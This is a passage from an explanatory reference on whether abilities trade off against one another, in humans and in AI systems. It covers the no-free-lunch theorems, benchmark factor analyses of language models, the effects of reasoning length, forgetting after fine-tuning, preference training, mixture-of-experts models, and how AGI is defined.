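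There is also evidence that enhancing one trait can harm others. High doses of caffeine often make people anxious and less steady with their hands. Shereshevskii, a Russian man whose memory seemed to have no limit, complained that he couldn't remember faces because their expressions kept changing. People who can hold a lot in mind at once often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are supposed to ignore.

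These examples are weak evidence that abilities compete. Caffeine affects the whole body, so unsteady hands don't show that alertness and fine control draw on the same resource. Shereshevskii might have been bad at faces even with an ordinary memory. A person who misses their name in a conversation they are supposed to ignore is doing the task well.

The evolutionary argument itself is stronger, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Natural selection balances an ability against everything else that affects reproduction, including food, disease and childbirth. A wider pelvis would make it easier to give birth to babies with large heads but harder to walk upright. This may help explain why human brains are not larger, but it doesn't mean that a better memory must weaken reasoning. It also gives no reason to expect the same balance in a computer, whose size isn't limited by childbirth.

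### Learning quickly or doing several things at once

People can talk while they walk, but hardly anyone can do two sums at once. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen argue that such limits arise because tasks share representations, the internal patterns that stand for things such as a colour or a position.

A neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, could be shown pictures of coloured shapes and respond by speaking or by pressing a key. It could learn four tasks, reporting either the colour or the shape in either way. The efficient design has one group of internal units for colour and another for shape, each connected to both responses. What the network learns about colour while speaking then also helps it report colour with a key.

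The tasks interfere when the network has to say the colour and press a key for the shape at the same time. Both groups of units and both responses have to be active, so the colour also influences the key press and the shape also influences the speech. In effect, the network is attempting all four tasks at once. Giving each task its own group of units would prevent this interference, but the network would need four groups instead of two and would have to learn to recognise each colour twice. With ten kinds of input and ten kinds of response, it would need 100 groups instead of ten.

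Ravi, Musslick and colleagues tested this with a larger network in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020). The network received a GPS position and a camera image for a simulated drone flying over the sea. From either input, it could report a location in the image or a type of object, such as a whale or a boat. The researchers varied the proportion of internal units that the tasks shared. With more sharing, the network learned faster but made more errors when it did two tasks together. It made some errors even with no sharing, so shared units can't be the only source of interference.

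In a second experiment, the network started with units heavily shared between tasks, and training could change them. The more often the network was trained on two tasks together, the further its representations of the tasks moved apart and the more slowly it learned.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how long the system will use what it learns. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, modelled an agent that chooses between shared and separate units to earn as much reward as possible. Over a wide range of conditions it chose shared units, learning quickly at the expense of being able to multitask later. In this model, an agent with shared units has to do tasks one after another. That reduces the reward for the second task by a fraction C, for the third by 2C, and so on. The two designs are equally good when

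C = 2 × E[n] × (1 − S/H) / E[n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of tasks the agent faces on one occasion, E means the average, S is the agent's expected number of lifetime successes on any one task with separate units, and H is the same number with shared units.

Sagiv and colleagues ran simulations in which 70% of occasions called for one task and 10% each called for two, three or four. Suppose the agent reaches 50% accuracy after 200 occasions with shared units and 400 with separate units. Over a lifetime of 1,000 occasions, it will have about 800 successes with shared units and 600 with separate ones. Sharing is then better unless taking turns reduces the reward for the second task by more than 40%. Over 10,000 occasions, the successes are about 9,800 and 9,600, and that threshold falls to 3%. Shared units are therefore better over a short life, but separate units are better over a long one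 if taking turns reduces the reward by any appreciable amount.

Machines can also avoid this trade-off because people can copy them. Ravi and colleagues point out that several copies of a trained network could each do a different task without interference, although memory and computation would grow with the number of tasks. Enlarging a single network may help much less. Sagiv and colleagues describe earlier work in which even modest overlap between tasks drastically limited how many a network could do at once, almost regardless of the network's size.

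A mind subject to this trade-off can have several abilities but is limited in using them at the same time. A network with shared units can learn all four tasks, and it learns them faster than one with separate units. This sharing might be one reason why abilities correlate positively in people.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The most general argument that abilities must compete comes from the no-free-lunch theorems. In one version, each case in a finite set has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees some of the labels and predicts one of the others. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases, with equal weight on each, every method of prediction is right exactly half the time.

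The proof is short. Every labelling has a partner that is identical except for the label the learner is trying to predict. Because the learner has the same evidence in both cases, it makes the same prediction, which is right for one and wrong for the other. (If the learner guesses at random, its chances of being right in the two cases still add up to one.)

For example, suppose a learner sees two binary digits and has to predict the third. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. The rule "switch to the other digit" is right for the rest: 001, 010, 101 and 110. Each rule is right for four of the eight possible sequences, and so is any other rule that predicts the third digit from the first two.

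If the digits instead record whether it rained on three successive days, in a place where each day's weather matches the previous day's 90% of the time, "repeat" is right 90% of the time and "switch" only 10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the eight sequences are no longer equally common. Treating them as equally common amounts to assuming that the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, which nobody could learn to predict from past days.

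Almost all possible problems are patternless in this way. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 cases, and in any fixed code, fewer than one in a million of them can have a description shorter than 80 binary digits. The few labellings with a simple pattern therefore barely affect an average that weights all labellings equally. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to beginners, similarly objects to using the theorem against general intelligence, because the theorem holds only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences.

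The theorem rules out a learner that is better than all others in every conceivable world. It also means that successful learning depends on some assumption about what the world is like, no matter how much computing power is available. But a learner can be good at predicting weather, language and chess moves if it is bad at predicting sequences that never occur, so the theorem doesn't require it to get worse at chess in order to get better at predicting weather.

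*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorems as uninteresting because a system only needs to do well in most environments, not all of them. It then asks whether generalising might still be very hard in realistic environments. A theorem showing this would matter much more, but it would need a different proof.

### Limits of brains and limits of any finite system

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human thinking to limits on time, computation and communication. Even an 80-year life contains only about 700,000 hours in which to learn everything. Each person has one brain with a fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Someone who wants to be both a surgeon and a concert violinist therefore has to practise both, even if many other people already have one skill or the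 other.

Computers don't have to share these limits. Griffiths notes that developers trained the language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person talking continuously would need over 5,000 years to say that many words. Developers can also copy what one system has learned into another and train a single system on experience that many copies gather in parallel.

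Brains are also limited by their materials. According to Del Giudice and Crespi, the brain uses about 20% of an adult's energy at rest, which works out at 15–20 watts. Even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 cm of brain. In that time, a signal in an optical fibre travels about 300 km.

| Limit | What it does to people | How far a machine can escape it |
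|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of practice | Hours spent on one skill are lost to another | Largely, where enough data or simulated practice is available |
| Size of the skull | Restricts the amount of neural tissue | Developers can add processors and memory |
| Energy supply | Makes extra neural activity expensive | Largely, at the cost of electricity and cooling |
| Slow nerve signals | Delay communication between distant regions | Mostly, though a very large machine still has delays |
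| Tasks that share representations | Prevent people from doing some tasks at once | By running separate copies |
| Noisy or missing information | Causes errors and slow adjustment to change | Only by obtaining better information |
| Problems that grow exponentially harder | Put exact solutions out of reach | Only slightly, by adding computing power |

The first five limits could make abilities compete in people without making them compete in a machine. The last two apply to machines as well as people, but they restrict how well any system can do at a particular task. They don't require it to get worse at one task as it gets better at another.

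### Could trade-offs rule out a mind that is better at everything?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel both argue that trade-offs make an all-round superior mind impossible. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that engineers can never maximise all of them in one design, so a general-purpose mind would be worse at each task than a mind specialised for it. He accepts that machines will exceed people in many dimensions, as calculators already do, but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares minds with physical machines, which together outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine outdoes an average person at everything.

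In *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, Hoel (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. He asks readers to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than the organisms that live there. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but nobody could build it. Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that is superior at everything, because adapting a brain or a network to one problem will handicap it at others. He doesn't want to rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, because it concerns all possible problems, so he proposes a broader no-free-lunch principle and supports it by analogy and examples.

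In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both, the blogger Kaura accepts that nobody can optimise everything but argues that the limits on human thinking come mostly from biology. Brains have to fit through a birth canal, shed heat and run on food, and their cells are already nearly so small that random misfiring becomes a serious problem. A machine could use better hardware, switch specialised parts on and off as needed, and connect them more efficiently than people can connect their minds by talking.

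Kelly and Hoel are right that a specialist should usually beat a generalist that has the same resources and is equally well designed, so no machine is likely to be the best possible for its size at everything. But more resources can increase both of two competing properties, as with a bigger image sensor. A machine with more resources than people could therefore be better than them at everything, unless people are already close to the limit for systems of any size.

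The resource model from the start of this reference gives a rough estimate of what a machine would need to combine many abilities. If every person has 100 units, someone who puts them all into one ability will score 100 on it and nothing on the rest. A machine could equal ten such specialists, each in a different ability, with 1,000 units, or 80 of them with 8,000. This case requires the most resources because it assumes that no two abilities share anything. At 20 watts each, 80 human brains would use 1.6 kilowatts, less than many electric kettles. Computers may need far more power than brains for the same work, but a data centre could supply even a thousand times as much, or 1.6 megawatts.

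This calculation assumes that developers can build a machine that matches a human specialist at each ability. Trade-offs give no reason to doubt that assumption, but they don't show that it is true. Kelly argues that only something very like brain tissue could reproduce human thinking at a useful speed. If he is right, adding more silicon processors might not help with any ability that requires human-like thinking. But a machine can outperform a person without thinking like one, as calculators do at arithmetic.

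The analogies with bodies are less convincing for software. An animal has to carry all its equipment everywhere, so armour slows it down even when nothing is attacking it. A crane that could also sprint would have to carry its lifting gear as it ran. But a stored program for translating French doesn't slow down a program for playing chess unless both are competing for the same processor or memory. Hoel's analogy is more relevant to abilities that have to share a network, because changing the network for one task may disrupt another. Developers sometimes see this happen, but they can also keep the networks separate.

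Abilities can be positively correlated across people even if they trade off within every person. Kaura's argument that these correlations seem to contradict Hoel's idea that abilities oppose each other therefore fails. Kaura's overall reply doesn't depend on this argument, because a machine could be given extra capacity even if human abilities did compete.

A system made of separate parts also needs a way to decide which part to use and what to do when they disagree. Del Giudice and Crespi cite mathematical models in which a system with limited computing resources can have lasting conflicts between its parts even when its overall design is the best possible. Choosing the right part is easy for a test labeled as a vocabulary test, but much harder for a problem that needs several abilities in an order nobody knows in advance. A collection of specialists could therefore equal every human record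 on separate tests and still do badly at work that combines those abilities.

Hoel later added a note to his essay conceding that individual AI systems could now do well at many tasks without the switching between modules that he had described. He still thought true superintelligence was impossible, but he expected to see AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime. His principle is hard to test in this form because he could count every new ability as short of superintelligence, and he gives no level of performance at which the trade-offs should start to appear.

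Extra resources run into some firm limits. In many scheduling and planning problems, the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* argues that no amount of intelligence can get around this if P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproven conjecture. If the conjecture is true, some problems have no fast general method for solving them, even though anyone can quickly check a proposed answer. When the best method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a million times more computing power raises the largest solvable n by only about 20. Shortcuts often give good approximate answers. People face the same limit, so it doesn't prevent a machine from outperforming the best humans.

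Missing information can also limit a machine. A machine with a thousand times more processors may extract more from a blurred photograph than a person can, but it can't recover details that left no trace in the image. Kelly makes a similar point about science, where researchers may have to wait months for cells to grow, no matter how well they reason. On such problems a machine might only match the best person or do slightly better, because there is little left to gain.

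## Do AI systems trade some abilities against others?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. They are convenient for studying trade-offs because researchers have given hundreds of them the same tests. A researcher can also change one thing about a model and test it again, which is much harder with a person. But large differences in resources can hide trade-offs between abilities when researchers compare models, just as they can when researchers compare people.

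### A positive manifold among models

AI models that score well on one benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models, tend to score well on others. An early factor analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, by Burnell and colleagues (2023), found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, after removing near-copies from an initial set of 3,862 models. They found a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

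Newer models show the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The leaderboard had usable scores for 421 configurations, each a model set to reason a given amount before answering, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance, well above the usual 40–60% for human test batteries. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor, across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

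Researchers disagree about how many other factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to one factor but keeps three, while the standard rule that Zhu applied kept only one. In Zhu's tests, the average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variance in benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, and a three-factor summary predicted 81%. This advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Models therefore seem to have different strengths and weaknesses, but these differences are small compared with the general factor.

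### How differences in resources could hide trade-offs

Models differ in resources far more than people do. These resources include size, which is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and training compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that training compute has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. Two models released two and a half years apart may therefore differ a hundredfold in training compute, and the newer one will probably be better at nearly everything.

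The range of models in a sample therefore affects the correlations. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates will tend to correlate more strongly. One benchmark includes models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in roughly the same order. Another includes only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can vary more from test to test.

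A strict trade-off could exist despite these correlations, as in the resource model of human abilities. Suppose each model scores s + t on one test and s − t on another, where s depends on its total resources and t on how its developers divided them. If s accounts for 89.5% of the variance in each score and t for the other 10.5%, the two tests correlate at 0.79, which is the average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks.

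Several researchers have tried to remove the effect of s. Kearns adjusted scores on 19 tasks for model size, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, with a few correlations becoming slightly negative. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* adjusted scores on five benchmarks for release date, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. When Zhu made the same adjustment, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real fall.

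These results don't establish that models with equal resources avoid trading abilities off, because size and release date are poor measures of resources. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in Kearns's tasks, and date explained about half the variance in Zhu's general factor. In the example above, removing half the variance in s lowers the correlation only from 0.79 to 0.62, while removing all of it would lower the correlation to −1. A fair test would compare models trained with the same compute on different mixtures of data, but leaderboards contain few such sets.

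Kearns argues that including model size in the statistical model breaks up a dominant factor that was mostly a stand-in for size. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance before the change, and the two largest accounted for 41% and 36% after it. But the split seems to come from Kearns's other change, transforming the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, which gave 41% and 37% without model size.

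### What remains after the general factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looks for trade-offs by removing the first component from scores on five benchmarks. The remaining scores correlated at −0.24 on average, which the paper interprets as specialisation hidden beneath general ability. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights on that component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. With five tests, that subtraction forces a mean correlation of −0.25.

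Grade-school arithmetic correlated with programming, and competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science. Arithmetic and graduate-level science had the most negative correlation of any pair, at −0.80. After the adjustment for release date, which does not force any correlation to be negative, the same pair correlated at +0.47, so models that were unusually good at one for their date were usually good at the other too.

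Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies a similar analysis to a larger collection of benchmarks, using estimates for missing scores. The first component captured about half the variance. The second was of borderline significance. It had positive weights on operating a computer and playing long games, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models.

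The second component was bound to weight some benchmarks positively and others negatively, because it has to be independent of a first component whose weights were all positive. But that requirement doesn't determine which benchmarks fall on which side, or make the models divide so neatly by company. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and that the work did not carry over to advanced mathematics. If so, the pattern would reflect where the company put its effort, and wouldn't imply that learning to program made any model worse at mathematics.

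Epoch AI uses the result to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Both would produce strong positive correlations. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which an all-round model is possible but each improvement needs its own data and compute.

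A more plausible conflict appears in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025). After allowing for a general factor, it found a negative correlation between scores on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model that always gives the most familiar continuation will do well on HellaSwag and badly on TruthfulQA. But a model could learn to answer differently depending on whether it is asked what is true or what usually comes next.

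### When reasoning makes answers worse

Many models can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. This generally helps with problems that need several steps, but it can harm performance on others. In 2024 Liu and colleagues looked for such cases in psychology, where experiments had shown that people do some tasks worse when they put their thinking into words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of task on which models also got worse:

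- deciding whether strings of letters fit a hidden grammar, after seeing examples
- recognising a face among others that match the same description
- learning to classify items when some are exceptions to the rule

In the face task, describing faces in words might hurt a model's performance. If "brown hair and a narrow nose" fits every face in the set, a model that relies on that description loses the details that would tell them apart.

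Later experiments that tested the same models with and without reasoning have given mixed results. Haznitrama and colleagues used matrix puzzles, in which the solver works out the missing item in a grid of patterns. Switching reasoning off improved performance on a text version with eight possible answers (p = 0.021). It made no significant difference when the models had to write their own answer (p = 0.83) or when the puzzles were images (p = 0.17). The researchers think wrong options are more likely to mislead a model that reasons at length. They also report that two models reasoned for so long that they reached their output limits, so some of the harm from reasoning may have come from unfinished answers.

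*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations with individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when given one worked example. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks where it was already close to perfect. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really meant but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes changed a correct first answer to a wrong one as it reasoned.

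Models also tend to fail more often when they reason for longer, as *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found on questions about what other people believe. Harder questions probably cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, so the correlation alone does not show that longer reasoning does harm. But limiting the length of reasoning reduced the problem, which is much better evidence that some of the extra reasoning was harmful.

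*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy follows an inverted U as reasoning gets longer. A simple model produces this shape. Suppose that each step has a 20% chance of finding the key idea, if the model has not already found it, and a 2% chance of introducing a fatal mistake. After n steps the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.98ⁿ

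Accuracy is 46% after 3 steps, peaks at 73% after 11, and falls to 45% after 40. If a better model has a 50% chance of finding the idea at each step, its accuracy peaks at 88% after only 5 steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research by Wu and colleagues, who also found that the best length became shorter as models became more capable. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes errors in long reasoning to limits on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. In the simple model, better attention would correspond to a lower chance of a mistake at each step.

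A model that can either reason or answer directly still has both abilities, so choosing the right mode for each task avoids the harm. Suppose direct answers are right 90% of the time on intuitive tasks and 60% on mathematics, while long reasoning is right 70% of the time on intuitive tasks and 95% on mathematics. With equal numbers of each task, always reasoning gives 82.5% accuracy and always choosing the better mode gives 92.5%. A chooser that picks the better mode 80% of the time on both kinds of task reaches 87%, but one that picks it less than about 64% of the time does worse than always reasoning.

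A developer who turns off a language model's reasoning to help it learn hidden statistical patterns may also increase its implicit social bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the finding that reasoning harms this kind of learning, and reports that reasoning also reduces bias on tests of associations about social groups.

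### Forgetting what earlier training taught

Fine-tuning is additional training on a narrower set of examples. It can damage earlier skills because it changes parameters that those skills depend on. Suppose two tasks share a single parameter w, and the error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A sets w to 1. Training afterwards on B alone moves w to 3, which removes all the error on B but raises the error on A from 0 to 4.

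Training on an equal mixture of both tasks would set w to 2 and leave an error of 1 on each. Mixed data therefore prevents the worst forgetting, but it can't eliminate the error on both tasks when they need different values of the same parameter. A second parameter that the model uses only for task B would remove the conflict. If both tasks worked best at the same value of w, there would also be no conflict, and training on one would help the other.

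In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of training in more than 4,000 models submitted to a public leaderboard. They estimated a general factor and a separate factor for each of six benchmarks, and related these to model size and type of training. A tenfold increase in size raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to a knowledge test by 0.52, but had little effect on the other five specific factors. Larger models were therefore better overall, with a slight extra advantage in knowledge.

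Hardy and colleagues' main evidence for a trade-off concerns instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. It raised the factor for following precise instructions by 1.82 but lowered the one for "soft reasoning", which is based on solving puzzles in long stories, by 1.03. The gain is much better established than the loss. Judging from their reliability figures, the estimated gain varied by only about 0.2 (one SD) when they repeated the analysis with different samples of questions, while the estimated loss varied by about 1.1, so the true loss could easily be close to zero. They also write that soft reasoning falls slightly as models get larger, but the coefficient in their results is positive (+0.04).

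We can look for forgetting in the same results by comparing models that had only pretraining, the initial training, with models that were trained further. We calculated the figures below by subtracting Hardy and colleagues' coefficients from one another.

| Type of model, compared with pretrained only | General factor | Mathematics | Soft reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for a particular domain | +0.03 | +0.18 | −0.31 |
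| Trained for chat, including from human preferences | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| Pretrained further on new text | −0.32 | −0.13 | +0.02 |

Fine-tuning for a domain shows no general damage. Further pretraining does, and its −0.32 is about what we would expect from halving a model's size. This could be forgetting, but developers often use further pretraining to teach a model another language, and these benchmarks are in English, so they would register a loss in English but not a gain in the new language. The rows also contain different models made by different people. A controlled study would test each model before and after the extra training and include a version trained with some of the original data mixed in.

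### Losing variety and calibration

Developers often train a model on human preferences. People compare its answers, and the developer rewards the kinds they prefer, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If p is the original probability of an answer, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training has probabilities proportional to

p × e^(r/β)

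Suppose a model gives three acceptable answers to a question with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Raters like the first slightly better, so it earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If β is 0.5, the new probabilities are 88%, 7% and 5%. The chance that two people who ask the question get the same answer rises from 38% to 78%.

The same calculation shows how training can harm calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If these were three answers to a factual question, and the first was correct in half of such cases, the original model's 50% would be well calibrated. The trained model would give that answer a probability of 88% but still be right only half the time.

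A larger model would not avoid this, because the formula doesn't contain the model's size. A stronger penalty would help. With β at 2, the first answer's probability would rise only to 62%, but the model would follow people's preferences less closely. This is a real design trade-off, because one set of probabilities can't both concentrate on the favourite answer and keep the original spread. The limit doesn't apply to the system as a whole, since a company can keep the original model for when it needs variety or accurate probabilities, or reward accurate statements of confidence directly.

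### Mixture-of-experts routing

Some models reduce sharing by using only part of the network at a time. An ordinary "dense" language model has many layers, and in each one every token of text goes through the same large block of calculations. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Training adjusts the router and the experts together.

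Suppose each layer of a model has 64 experts and uses two of them for each token. If one expert from each layer adds up to 1 billion parameters, and the parts that every token uses have 6 billion, the model stores 70 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for any token. It therefore needs roughly a ninth as much computation as a dense model with 70 billion parameters. If two tasks use different experts, training on one can also change its experts' parameters without disturbing the other.

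The main drawback is memory use. At two bytes per parameter, this model takes up 140 gigabytes, whereas a dense model that does as much calculation per token takes up 16. Developers usually have to split the experts across several chips, which then spend time passing tokens to one another. Each expert is also trained on only about one token in 32. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts early in training, the rest learn little, so developers have to make it distribute tokens more evenly.

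The router chooses experts for each token in each layer, so a single sentence may pass through dozens of them. Despite the name, there isn't one expert for French and another for chess. Conflicting tasks can still interfere with each other in the example's 6 billion shared parameters and in any expert that serves both tasks.

Hardy and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models scored 0.84 lower on the general factor than other models of the same size. If the leaderboard counts all stored parameters, they perform like dense models about one-sixth as large. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example would then perform like a dense model with about 11 billion parameters, which is still more than the 8 billion it uses per token. But the leaderboard includes many models that hobbyists made by merging others, so professionally trained ones may do better. The effect on five of the six specific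 factors was close to zero, and the sixth, knowledge, was slightly lower, so routing did not noticeably tilt these models towards any particular skill.

### Which losses remain at fixed compute?

If developers can't use more compute, each page of training text in one language or subject takes the place of a page in another. This harms the model's ability in the old subject less when the new text also helps it learn that subject. Suppose the error in English is inversely proportional to the 0.1 power of the amount of useful training text. A model trained on half English and half Chinese, with no transfer between them, would have 7% more error in English than one trained entirely on English. If each page of Chinese were worth half a page of English, the extra error would be 3%.

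The same is true of mathematics. Adding pages of mathematics also makes a model better at science if they help it solve science problems more than the pages they replaced did. The model probably gets slightly worse at poetry or law if the replaced pages were about those subjects. The mixture of training text therefore determines which abilities are traded against each other. A routing system doesn't remove the trade-off, because the total amount of training text is still fixed.

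Comparing a model's scores in two languages isn't enough to measure how much training on one reduced its ability in the other. *BrainBench* found that models averaged 2.6 percentage points lower in Chinese than in English, although Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher in Chinese. To measure the effect of the Chinese training data, someone would have to train the same model again without it.

Long reasoning on one problem also leaves less computation for others when the model is in use. A limit of 10,000 tokens allows one solution of that length or ten answers of 1,000 tokens each. Reasoning at length only where it helps wastes fewer tokens, but a hard problem that needs all 10,000 still leaves none for other problems.

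With more compute, developers can supply both the training and the reasoning. In the example with no transfer, doubling the text while keeping the same mixture would remove the 7% loss in English. If the model stayed the same size, this would double the training compute, an increase that would take developers about four months at the rate of growth Kearns shows. A model that trades some English ability for Chinese could therefore still be better at English than the one it replaces, and its scores would not show the trade-off.

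## Could a machine surpass every human at every narrow ability?

If developers keep adding training data and computing power, AI systems may improve even at abilities that compete with one another, and a machine might eventually outperform everyone at everything. Whether that is possible depends partly on which people and abilities the claim covers.

### Which humans?

Surpassing "every human" could mean beating the average person on each test, the best person on each test, or all people taken together. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation published in 2025, people averaged 60%, but each puzzle was solved by at least two people. A machine that scored 80% would therefore beat the average test-taker and still fail on puzzles that some people can solve.

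A group of people can achieve a perfect score together even if none of them is exceptional. Suppose ten people try a puzzle, each with an independent 60% chance of solving it. At least two of them will solve it 99.8% of the time. Ten average people can therefore solve almost all such puzzles between them, even though each would score about 60% alone. A machine allowed ten attempts would benefit similarly, so a fair comparison has to account for the number of attempts.

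Researchers usually judge AI against a much lower standard than the best person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It explicitly does not require AGI to equal the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. A system could therefore score 100% on its scale and still be worse than millions of people at any particular ability.

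*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. It lists ten abilities and describes two hypothetical systems, one above the median on all ten and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. If each pair of abilities correlates at 0.41 and scores are normally distributed, about 6% of people are above the median on all ten, and fewer than 12 in a million reach the 99th percentile on all ten. But if the sample represented all 8 billion people, 80 million of them would beat the 99th-percentile system on any given ability.

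Burnell and colleagues also consider requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but they note that a maximum's uncertainty is hard to estimate. The best person in a sample is also far from the best in the world. If researchers test 1,000 people at random, the chance that one more person would beat them all is 1 in 1,001, however scores are distributed, so on average about 8 million people worldwide would do so. To find out whether a machine equals the human record, researchers would have to compare the machine with people already known to be exceptional, such as memory champions.

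### Which abilities?

Most lists of abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's three layers with a similar model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives one version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out abilities that are mainly physical or sensory, such as smell, touch and movement, and group the rest under ten headings.

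That choice can decide the answer. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives perception and movement half the total weight. A system with full marks for language and reasoning but none for perception and movement would score only 50%. Its lack of movement would not lower its score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

A machine that was better than people at every ability on a list would come out ahead however the abilities were weighted. But the claim that it surpassed people at every ability would depend even more on what the list contained, because one more ability could make it false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that fixing the list in advance stops a system from passing on a favourable subset. Fixing the list also stops critics from adding whichever task the machine fails.

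The list also must not divide abilities too finely. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) discusses image-recognition programs that misidentify a picture after changes people can't see. If recognising each picture counted as a separate ability, almost any machine would fail at some of them, and so would people, because they fall for optical illusions. An ability such as recognising objects therefore has to mean average performance over a wide range of pictures.

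Even with only 80 abilities, a machine could be likely to beat the best person at each one but unlikely to do so at all of them. If it had a 95% chance at each, and the results were independent, it would have less than a 2% chance of succeeding at all 80. With a 99% chance at each, it would have about a 45% chance. The chance would be higher if machines that succeeded at some abilities also tended to succeed at others, as the positive correlations among AI benchmarks suggest.

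### Combining the skills that machines already have

One reason to think a machine could surpass every human at every narrow ability is that machines already do so at many, including chess and arithmetic. Developers can also combine many programs into one system that switches between them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that a system with all the abilities of existing AI programs would on average outperform any person, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

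Yampolskiy's claim is weaker than saying a machine would be better at everything, because it concerns average performance across all possible problems. These include many that people can't solve at all, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or a person's age from a picture of the retina. With enough problems like these, a machine would be ahead on average even if it could not follow a children's story.

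Combining programs also can't supply an ability that no program has. Yampolskiy adds that computers can run any algorithm that a person uses. If human thinking consists of algorithms, a computer could in principle have every human ability. But nobody knows the algorithms behind most abilities, so developers have to find their own way to do each task.

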